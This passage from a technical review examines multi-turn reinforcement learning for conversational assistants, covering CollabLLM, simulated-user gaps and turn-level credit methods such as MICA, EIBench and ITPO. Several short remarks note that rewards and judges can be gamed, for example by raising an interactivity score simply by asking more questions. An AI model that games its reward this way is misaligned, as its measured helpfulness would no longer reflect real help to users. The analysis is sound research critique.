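| Draft, scored at once | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Question, scored at once | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Draft, continuation 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Draft, continuation 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Draft, continuation 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Question, continuation 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
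| Question, continuation 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Question, continuation 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The draft wins by 0.50 to 0.38 if the replies are scored immediately. But the question wins by 0.90 to 0.40 when scores are averaged over the continuations, because after the draft the man has to read a long plan and then correct it.

In the last continuation, he replies that he doesn't know, and the assistant writes a generic plan. If he always answered like that, the question would average 0.20, which is lower than the draft's score. A useful answer brings an average of 1.25, so asking scores higher than drafting if more than 19 per cent of his answers are useful (0.20 ÷ 1.05). Without the interactivity rating, that figure would be 29 per cent. The rating therefore makes asking score higher in some cases where the question doesn't improve the plan enough to justify the effort.

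Wu and colleagues describe a similar case from their coding task. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave a complete function that also deleted common words, which the user hadn't requested, and the other asked about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness favoured the complete function. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, because the function was wrong and the question contained no code. Scoring the replies over the next two or three exchanges gave the question a much higher reward.

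### Results with simulated and real users

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on three tasks: helping a simulated user reproduce an online article, write code or solve a hard maths problem. They compared the trained model with the original, and with the original prompted to ask clarifying questions. The table shows results for the version of CollabLLM that ran new simulations during training.

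| | Untrained | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the article (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens per conversation, average of tasks | 2,490 | 2,200 | 1,890 |
| Interactivity (0–100), average of tasks | 37 | 47 | 68 |

Wu and colleagues put the overall gain in task success over the prompted model at 18.5 per cent, but this is relative. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. The 4-point gain amounts to eight more maths problems solved out of 200, which could be luck. Interactivity rose much more, but the training rewarded it directly. Under the judge's instructions, an assistant that asks all the relevant questions also gets the top mark, so a model can raise this score just by asking more.

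Another comparison on the writing task gives better evidence that looking ahead matters. The researchers trained one model on all three parts of the reward, scored immediately, and trained others on the same parts scored after one, two or three more exchanges. The models trained to look ahead wrote documents closer to the original, used fewer tokens and were more interactive.

None of these measures records when the model asked its questions. Researchers could test whether training changed the order of moves by counting how often the model asked a question before its first full draft, and comparing that with the rate expected if the same number of questions were placed at random in the conversation.

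A test on unfamiliar material suggests that the model learned partly to ask for clarification at the right time and partly just to ask more often. It asked about 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent before training, but also about 28 per cent of clear ones, up from 10 per cent. Asking unnecessary questions is a drawback in therapy, where models already ask more than human therapists do.

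In the study with real users, 201 online workers each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6 per cent over the untrained model and reduced the time spent by 10.4 per cent. Fifty-seven per cent of its users rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39 per cent for the untrained model. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 60 people, and in groups that small, this gap is only just larger than chance might produce.

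The comparison with the assistant that was only prompted to ask questions is more informative. CollabLLM's users finished 15.6 per cent faster than that assistant's users, and one participant complained that the prompted assistant asked "the same questions over and over." Training a model on whether its questions help the rest of the conversation therefore seems to work better than instructing it to ask them. One participant said CollabLLM also asked for information they had already given, a milder form of the same fault.

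### Comparing whole conversations

Google researchers had earlier dropped scores for single replies. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had a judge read two complete conversations that began from the same prompt and choose the better one. Their example is a seller whose opening price looks too high by itself but makes sense as part of a strategy. Similarly, a rater can't tell whether a chatbot should have asked for more details without seeing the user's answer and how the chatbot used it.

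One verdict on a whole conversation doesn't show which replies deserve the credit, so the researchers trained a second model to estimate this. It reads the conversation so far and predicts how likely the finished conversation is to be preferred to another one by the same assistant. The training signal for a reply is called its advantage:

A = Q − V

V is the predicted chance of winning before the reply, and Q is the chance once the assistant has given it. Suppose a teacher's chance is 50 per cent, and asking how the student likes to learn raises it to 60 per cent. The question's advantage is +0.10, so training makes it more likely at that point. If starting a lecture would lower the chance to 35 per cent, its advantage is −0.15. (The full formula also penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting point.)

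They tested the method on conversations in which one model taught another. The student preferred a particular way of learning, such as class discussion, and the teacher didn't know this preference in advance. In one sample conversation, the student asks for a discussion, the teacher insists on lecturing, and the student gives up. Google's Gemini Ultra judged the results. The best method based on whole conversations beat training on single replies in 72 per cent of comparisons when both were used on a small model, and in over 90 per cent when both were used on a model about four times larger.

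One of the weaker methods in this experiment resembles CollabLLM. It took two possible replies, continued the conversation from each to the end, and compared the outcomes. It won 49 per cent of comparisons against a method in which a judge looked at the two replies and imagined their effects, and 37 per cent against the best method. Shani and colleagues suggest that such estimates go out of date because the model changes during training and would no longer continue the conversation in the same way. CollabLLM can avoid this by running new simulations as the model changes. The version trained this way did slightly better on all three tasks than a similar version trained on conversations generated in advance.

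Wu and colleagues object that methods based on finished conversations learn only which replies go along with good outcomes, not which ones cause them. This objection seems too harsh on the teaching experiment, where the model tried out its own replies during training and learned from the results. A different weakness of the experiment is that Gemini Ultra's instructions described a good teacher as one who encourages questions and participation, so a teacher could win for being interactive even if the student learned nothing.

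### The cost of answering too early

The case for asking first is stronger if an early answer does harm beyond wasting a turn. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. The simulated user gives at most one piece per message, and the conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the pieces run out.

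Across 15 models and six tasks, performance was on average 39 per cent lower when the models received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. The models kept 95 per cent of their performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so splitting up the wording wasn't the main cause of the drop. For coding and maths, the researchers also grouped the conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer.

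| First attempt at a full answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

The grouping may make this evidence for waiting look stronger than it is. Laban and colleagues describe the fifths as shares of the conversation's turns. If they counted only turns that took place, a correct first attempt would always fall in the last fifth because it ended the conversation, while a wrong attempt made at the same point would fall in an earlier fifth because the conversation went on. Later fifths would then show higher scores even if timing made no difference. Measuring progress by the share of pieces revealed would avoid the problem.

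GPT-4o scored 90.9 on four of the tasks when it received all the pieces in one message, and 59.1 when they were spread over the conversation. When the user spread them out and then repeated them all in a final message, it scored 76.6. That last message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining 14-point loss must come from the earlier part of the conversation, probably from the model's own early guesses. Across all the models, even correct programs were on average 27 per cent longer in split conversations, which suggests that models build on earlier attempts instead of starting again.

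These results are stronger evidence for holding back than for asking questions. The simulated user reveals another piece of information whether or not the model asks for it, so a model that just said "go on" would get as much information as one that asked good questions. If a real person volunteered nothing after the first message, only the questions would help.

Newer models still have the problem, but less severely. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on more recent models and found that the average loss had fallen from 39 to 33 per cent. Some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks. *TurnWise* (2026) also found that GPT-5 Chat did worse in longer conversations than in single replies.

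In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran a similar test on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, using questions that require several facts. Performance fell by 17 per cent when the models answered from memory, and by 11.7 per cent when they could consult documents retrieved using everything the user had said so far. These losses aren't directly comparable with Laban's because the tasks differ.

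Training can remove most of the performance loss that small models show when a task is split across messages. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used a model that was given the whole task at once to teach a copy of itself that was given the task in pieces. The copies reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance. This fits the argument in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that the models can do these tasks but misjudge what the user wants.

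### Simulated users who answer too readily

CollabLLM learned to ask questions from a simulated user whose instructions made questions useful. GPT-4o-mini played the user, with a prompt to be vague early in the conversation and to provide any necessary details the assistant asked for. The prompt also included the answer, such as the finished article, so a question was usually needed and almost always worked. A real writer may not know what they want yet, and a man who is embarrassed about his drinking may not say which evenings are hardest. In the invented example, the question is the wrong move if fewer than about one man in five would answer it usefully, but a model trained with such a cooperative user would ask anyway.

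*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how simulated users differ from people. In the study, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and then 31 simulated users did the same tasks with the same assistant.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
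| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at the start and were less likely to blame the assistant when something went wrong. The assistant completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues identified traits such as politeness by matching words, so the percentages for individual traits are approximate. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between the behaviour of 24 simulated users and that of real users on coding and writing tasks, which are closer to CollabLLM's.

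Unrealistic simulated users matter for training only if they produce worse assistants. Suh, Raj and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) by training copies of one small model that differed only in their simulated user. One copy practised with a language model instructed to act like a person, much as in CollabLLM. Another practised with a model that the researchers had first trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots. They then recruited 283 people for writing tasks modelled on CollabLLM's study.

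| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-played user, against untrained | 51% |
| Trained with the user based on real messages, against untrained | 58% |
| Trained with the user based on real messages, against trained with the role-played user | 57% |

Training with the role-played user produced no detectable benefit for real people, although it raised the assistant's score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The other assistant scored 88.7 with the role-played user, so testing with that user alone would have made the two look equally good. With the more realistic user, the first assistant scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. CollabLLM's simulated results have the same limitation, because GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and testing.

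This doesn't refute CollabLLM's own results with people. Suh and colleagues used a smaller model and a different reward, a model judge's score for the whole conversation. Their participants also chose between two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. This puts questions at a disadvantage, because a participant who preferred an immediate draft to a good question never saw whether the question would have led to a better draft. CollabLLM's participants spent the whole conversation with one assistant, which is a fairer test of a model trained to look ahead. An experiment that combined this design with the two kinds of simulated user would help settle the matter.

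Training simulated users on real messages isn't a complete solution either. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialized models trained to imitate users or behave more like humans. All four resembled real customers less than the best general-purpose models did, probably because they were worse at following detailed instructions about whom to play. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to tell GPT-5-mini to act more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

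Counselling would be even harder, because it has no finished article or correct answer to measure success against. A developer could have the simulated client report whether the conversation helped, but GPT-5.1 rated the customer-service assistant much more generously than people did. The simulated client might also say it had decided to cut down after any sensible question, and training would then reward the model for asking that question.

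## Sharing credit among the turns of a supportive conversation

*MICA* uses a model judge to estimate, after every reply, how far a simulated user still is from feeling supported. Training on these estimates turn by turn produced better results on a test of emotional support than training on one total per conversation, although both methods used the same judgements. However, the researchers did not label the models' moves, so the improvement is not evidence that the models ordered their moves better.

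### One score for every turn

The baseline is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for maths problems. The model writes a group of answers to one question, 64 in that work, and a reward model scores each. The training signal for an answer, its advantage, is:

A = (score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Every word of the answer gets the same advantage, so every turn of a conversation does too, just as every reply had the same return under the whole-conversation grader.

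Zhang's survey argues that a single score works reasonably well for one long answer, where few decisions matter, but becomes less informative as the number of turns grows. It cites software agents that learned to repeat the same actions because the score didn't distinguish useful steps from redundant ones.

*DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of a solution. It compared the step scores across the group, then credited each step with its own score plus those of all later steps. MICA uses similar components for conversations.

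### Distance from a supported state

The simulated users and the judge come from *EMPA*, a benchmark by Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), and an overlapping team adapted them for MICA. One model plays a user with a personality, memories and a current crisis. A second judges each reply, and a third, called the director, guides how the user's state develops. *EMPA* evaluates whole conversations because each reply can look supportive while the conversation still misses what the person needs.

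The judge tracks three needs: to be understood, to be comforted, and to be encouraged to act. Each need is a coordinate (*x*, *y* or *z*) that reaches zero when the conversation has met it. The user's distance from a fully supported state is:

φ = √(x² + y² + z²)

The reward for a turn is the amount by which it reduces this distance:

r<sub>t</sub> = φ<sub>t−1</sub> − φ<sub>t</sub>

Suppose the man who drinks after work starts at a distance of 10. The helper reflects back that a drink gets him through the evening, and the distance falls to 8. The helper then asks what happens on the mornings he misses. He feels exposed, and the distance rises to 9. After he answers, the helper says that hiding those mornings from everyone sounds exhausting, and the distance falls to 3.

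MICA also calculates each turn's return, but with a discount on later rewards:

R<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + γr<sub>t+1</sub> + γ²r<sub>t+2</sub> + …

The discount γ is 0.95 in MICA, but the arithmetic is easier to follow without one (γ = 1).

| Turn | Distance before | Distance after | Reward | Return, no discount | Return, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reflection | 10 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 6.47 |
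| 2. Question | 8 | 9 | −1 | 5 | 4.70 |
| 3. Reflection | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 |

The question has a negative reward but a positive return, because the large gain came after it. A model that learned only from immediate rewards would tend to avoid such questions.

### Two comparisons for each turn

MICA compares the reward and the return with different groups of numbers. It compares each return with the returns at the same turn of other conversations about the same scenario. It compares each reward with the rewards at every turn of all those conversations, including its own:

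A<sup>turn</sup> = (R<sub>t</sub> − average return at turn t) ÷ standard deviation of returns at turn t

A<sup>group</sup> = (r<sub>t</sub> − average of all rewards) ÷ standard deviation of all rewards

A = ½A<sup>turn</sup> + ½A<sup>group</sup>

The researchers chose different groups because returns in their training data changed systematically over a conversation, whereas immediate rewards showed no clear trend.

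MICA runs four conversations per scenario, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose that in the second conversation the man's distance goes from 10 to 11, 12 and back to 11. Its rewards are −1, −1 and 1, and its undiscounted returns are −1, 0 and 1. The six rewards in the two conversations have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 2.52. The first conversation's turns then have these advantages:

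| Turn | From the return | From the reward | MICA | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reflection | +1 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +1 |
| 2. Question | +1 | −0.79 | +0.10 | +1 |
| 3. Reflection | +1 | +1.99 | +1.49 | +1 |

GRPO reinforces all three replies equally. MICA mainly reinforces the last one and still gives the question a little credit despite its drawback. But that credit depends on the other conversation. If the distance in that conversation had fallen steadily from 10 to 9, 8 and 7, the question's advantage would have been −0.12, and training would have slightly discouraged the question even though it and its consequences were the same.

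Comparing returns at the same turn can also favour later replies in conversations that started poorly, because the undiscounted return is the distance before the turn minus the final distance. Suppose two conversations both end at a distance of 1, but before the third turn one user is at 3 and the other is at 8. Their returns from the third turn are 2 and 7. The comparison favours the later replies in the second conversation, although the first helper may have helped more in the earlier turns. Immediate rewards give some credit for that early help, which is a good reason to use them alongside returns.

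### Did the question cause the later gain?

The distances 10, 8, 9 and 3 give the question a return of 5 whether it helped or hurt. The helper may have learned what to say next from the man's answer about his mornings. Without the question, the last reply would then have been generic and left him at 7, so the question improved the ending by 4. Or the last reply may have been one that would have worked anyway, and would have brought him to 2 if the question hadn't upset him. In that case, the question made the ending worse by 1.

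Zhang's survey includes a general proof that if something outside the transcript affects both the action and the outcome, two worlds can produce identical records even though the action helps in one and harms in the other. The survey therefore treats scores from judges and predictive models as stand-ins for causal credit unless researchers check them against actual reruns. Here, a rerun would mean returning the simulated man to the moment before the question, trying a different reply and continuing the conversation, much like the simulated continuations used to train CollabLLM.

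Some methods for software agents get a similar comparison without reruns. The survey describes GiGPO, which finds states that several runs reach, such as the same page of a shopping site, and compares what the agent did next in each run. Supportive conversations rarely reach the same state after the opening. If one helper begins with a reflection and another with advice, the man replies differently, and from then on the two helpers are responding to different histories. Even two slightly different reflections can lead to different replies.

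Researchers could force matches by branching at every turn, but four possible replies at each of 15 turns would produce about 1.07 billion (4<sup>15</sup>) conversations. Branching at a few selected turns would be feasible and could show how often MICA's credit has the same sign as the effect of changing a reply.

Another option is a learned critic, a model that predicts the eventual result. Shani and colleagues used one in their teaching experiment. The survey covers several turn-level critics, including ArCHer, AgentPRM and Turn-PPO. MICA doesn't use a critic because its developers consider one hard to train over long conversations.

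Critics can work well in other settings. In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that estimates the value of whole turns and of the words within them. Their agents outperformed ones trained with GRPO and GiGPO on simulated household tasks, online shopping, box-pushing puzzles and science tasks. The critic needed only two of the original model's layers, so it took much less compute to run. These tasks have clear goals, though, so the results don't show how well a critic would predict whether someone will feel supported.

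### When order cancels out

Adding the rewards in the drinking example gives (10 − 8) + (8 − 9) + (9 − 3) = 10 − 3 = 7. The middle distances cancel, so any route from 10 to 3 has the same undiscounted total. The order of the helper's moves affects that total only if it changes the man's final distance.

This differs from an explicit order rule, which penalizes early advice even if it does no harm. The difference may be an advantage, since some people want advice straight away. But it also means that the reward contains no information about order unless the simulated user and the judge react to the order of the moves.

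The order of replies can affect the rewards for individual turns even when it doesn't affect the total. Suppose a user is 6 units away from feeling understood and 8 away from feeling comforted, so the overall distance is √(36 + 64) = 10. One reply fully meets the first need and another fully meets the second, in either order.

| Order | Distances | Rewards | Total | Discounted total, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
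| Comfort, then understanding | 10, 6, 0 | 4, 6 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Understanding, then comfort | 10, 8, 0 | 2, 8 | 10 | 9.6 |

The discount slightly favours comforting first, but only because comfort is the larger need here. It would favour the opposite order for a user who mainly needed to feel understood. The preference could be stronger if, for example, an early analysis made the user defensive and the later comfort less effective. The final distances would then differ too.

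### Results on EMPA

The researchers trained four sizes of Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba. They compared MICA with GRPO and with a method that used only immediate turn rewards. The GRPO score for a conversation was the sum of its turn rewards, so all three methods started with the same information. The table gives the average scores on EMPA, which has 30 test cases.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Turn rewards alone | MICA |
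|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |

Replacing the total reward with separate turn rewards raised Qwen3-32B's score by 4.7 points, and MICA raised it by another 5.9. After training with MICA, the model passed an average of 26.3 of the 30 cases, compared with 21.0 after GRPO. The methods ranked in the same order for all four models, but the gain from turn rewards ranged from 3.2 points for Qwen3-8B to 22.1 for Qwen2.5-7B.

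The method that used only turn rewards also compared those rewards across many scenarios, some harder than others, so part of MICA's lead over it may come from a fairer comparison group. A separate experiment removed this difference by testing each half of MICA's formula on its own.

| Model | Immediate rewards only | Returns only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5 | 36.1 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 54.5 | 58.2 |

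Using both halves beat the better single half by 3.0 points for one model and 3.7 for the other. Looking ahead therefore helped in these tests, but the benefit was smaller than the overall gain from training.

Scoring a turn by the change in distance also worked better than scoring it by the distance that remained afterward. Remaining distance would rank a poor reply that took a user from 2 to 3 above a good one that took a user from 9 to 5. With immediate comparisons only, Qwen3-8B scored 38.5 with the reward based on change and 18.2 with the one based on remaining distance.

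Replacing the judge made little difference. The main runs used Qwen3-235B, and when the training was repeated with MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-4.7, the scores for any one model differed by at most 2.7 points. Some judges gave higher rewards overall than others, but they mostly agreed on which needs a reply had helped with. Because MICA compares rewards rather than using their absolute size, this agreement protects it against the quirks of one judge. It offers less protection against a flaw in the instructions, since all the judges received the same ones.

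The gains carried over to a final test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than the model used in training, played both the user and the judge. But training and the final test both used EMPA's three needs and scoring method. Qwen3-32B gained only 1.7 points on each of two other tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 15.3 on EMPA. Like CollabLLM's simulated results, the EMPA scores don't show how real people would respond.

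### Changing the shares but keeping the outcome

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, also reward changes in a simulated user's state, but they don't add up future rewards. Their simulator keeps two numbers from 0 to 100, one for the user's negative emotion and one for the relationship with the assistant. A turn earns a reward for lowering the first or raising the second:

r<sub>t</sub> = ½ × (fall in negative emotion ÷ 100) + ½ × (rise in relationship ÷ 100)

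Each conversation also gets a final score, based on how far the user moved towards a realistic good outcome or a clear failure. GRPO turns this score into one advantage for the conversation, and the turn rewards adjust it:

A<sub>t</sub> = A<sup>conversation</sup> + 15 × (r<sub>t</sub> − average turn reward in the conversation)

Suppose both numbers improve by 2 points, worsen by 1 and then improve by 6. The turn rewards are 0.02, −0.01 and 0.06, and the adjustments are −0.05, −0.50 and +0.55. If the conversation's advantage is +1, the three turns receive 0.95, 0.50 and 1.55. The adjustments add up to zero, so they move credit between turns without changing the average.

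Under this formula, a question with a low reward on its own turn can still get credit, but only because it belongs to a successful conversation. A large gain just after the question doesn't increase its share, and actually makes its adjustment more negative by raising the conversation's average turn reward. MICA's return, by contrast, lets the question share in the rewards of later turns.

EIBench has four kinds of scenario: support (comforting someone), defence (holding a boundary under pressure), repair (regaining trust after a mistake) and charm (building rapport). A score of 0 means the user ended up no better or worse, and 100 means every case ended successfully. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with parts of the method removed.

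| Training | Support | Defence | Repair | Charm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −43.3 | −21.4 | −35.9 | +14.6 | −22.4 |
| Final score only | −6.2 | −16.0 | −14.1 | +22.6 | −4.9 |
| Turn rewards added without subtracting their average | +23.6 | −2.0 | +7.8 | +14.2 | +10.0 |
| Full method | +43.5 | +0.2 | +15.6 | +37.8 | +22.4 |

Training on final scores alone raised the average from −22.4 to −4.9, and the full method raised it to +22.4. The difference between turn-level and dialogue-level training is larger here than MICA found for most of its models, although the scales aren't comparable. Subtracting the average matters because otherwise a conversation with many small improvements gets extra credit on every turn, on top of the credit for its outcome.

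The trained model also scored +16.6 with a second simulator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, up from −23.7 before training. In more than 4,000 comparisons, people ranked 15 existing models in roughly the same order as the training simulator did, with a correlation of 0.82. This supports using the simulator to compare models, but it is weaker evidence for the gains from training because people ranked only the existing models.

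### Inferring turn rewards from outcomes

MICA and EIBench both need something to assess the user after every turn. In *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose ITPO, which needs only the final outcome. They applied it to maths tutoring, document writing and medical recommendation, where it is easier to check whether a conversation succeeded.

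ITPO trains a second language model to predict outcomes through the probabilities it gives to the assistant's words. A turn's score is:

s<sub>k</sub> = β × sum over the turn's words of log(second model's probability ÷ original model's probability)

Here *k* is the turn and β is a constant. Training adjusts the second model so that successful conversations have high totals and unsuccessful ones have low totals. For example, if questions about missing facts appear mostly in successful conversations, training raises the probability that the second model gives them, and their scores rise.

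The best version then divides the final outcome among the turns:

share of turn k = e<sup>s<sub>k</sub>/η</sup> ÷ sum of e<sup>s<sub>j</sub>/η</sup> over all turns

The constant η controls how unequal the shares are. With η = 1 and scores of 1, 0 and 2, the turns get 24, 9 and 67 per cent of the outcome. If the outcome is 0.8, their rewards are about 0.20, 0.07 and 0.53. No turn can get a negative reward, so a harmful turn in a successful conversation still receives a small positive one. That reward counts against the turn only when other conversations did better at the same point.

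Wang and colleagues used the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to compare several ways of sharing credit among turns. The results below come from training that compared each conversation with the others in its group, much as GRPO does.

| How turns got credit | Maths answers correct | Similarity to target document | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Same score for every turn | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
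| Random shares of the score | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Shares from a model judge | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Shares from ITPO | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

The random shares gave every turn its own reward but did about as well as one score for all turns, so ITPO's benefit comes from which turns get more credit. Wang and colleagues report a 34.4 per cent gain over a single score in maths tutoring, but that figure includes a penalty for long replies. The share of correct answers rose by only 3.4 points, while the assistant's output fell from 1,440 tokens to 620.

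A learned critic with no turn rewards did worse than a single score in tutoring (26.8) and medicine (58.4) but better in document writing (40.6). These mixed results suggest that critics' success on household and shopping tasks may not carry over to conversations.

To check the inferred credit, three experts chose the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. The best version of ITPO matched 48 of the 64 choices, while Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58 and chance would be expected to match 16. But the experts judged the quality of the replies, so their choices don't show which replies caused the outcome. An awkward question that uncovers the crucial fact may help more than a good explanation that comes too late.

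### Did training change the order of moves?

None of the three studies reports whether training changed how often a model asked before advising or comforted before asking. The closest results concern length, the user's current needs and a single tutoring conversation.

MICA varied the weight on returns when training Qwen2.5-7B. EMPA conversations averaged 26.9 turns when returns had no weight and 32.3 when they had all of it. MICA interprets this as a shift towards sustained support and away from replies that end a conversation too soon. The longer conversations could reflect a better sequence, such as more listening before advice, but a model could also produce them by repeating the same reassurance for five more turns.

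They also measured whether each reply addressed the need that was greatest at that moment. A model that analysed a problem when the user needed comfort would score below zero. MICA improved these alignment scores for all three needs and all four models. The scores are evidence about timing, because the same comforting reply can score well at one point and badly at another. But a reply can comfort by reflecting, reassuring or asking a gentle question, so the scores don't measure the order of those moves.

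Any ordering is even harder to see in the one MICA conversation published in full. A user celebrates learning to parallel park, and the model responds with 12 turns of praise, reflection and encouragement, but no advice. The judge gave 11 of the 12 replies identical changes on all three needs. Scores that vary this little provide little basis for dividing credit among the turns.

In ITPO's tutoring example, the assistant's first response received the most credit from early in training, which Wang and colleagues link to the value of clearing up ambiguity early. The simulated student had deliberately left out part of the problem, so an early question was obviously useful. To learn whether position mattered, they would need to compare the credit given to the same question asked early and late.

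Before any more training with MICA, researchers could check whether its reward depends on the order of the moves. They could give a simulated user the reflection, question and advice from the original drinking example, with the advice first in one version and last in the other, and run each version many times. If the average final distance were the same for both, a model could learn little from the reward about whether to advise first or last, however the training method shared the reward among the turns.
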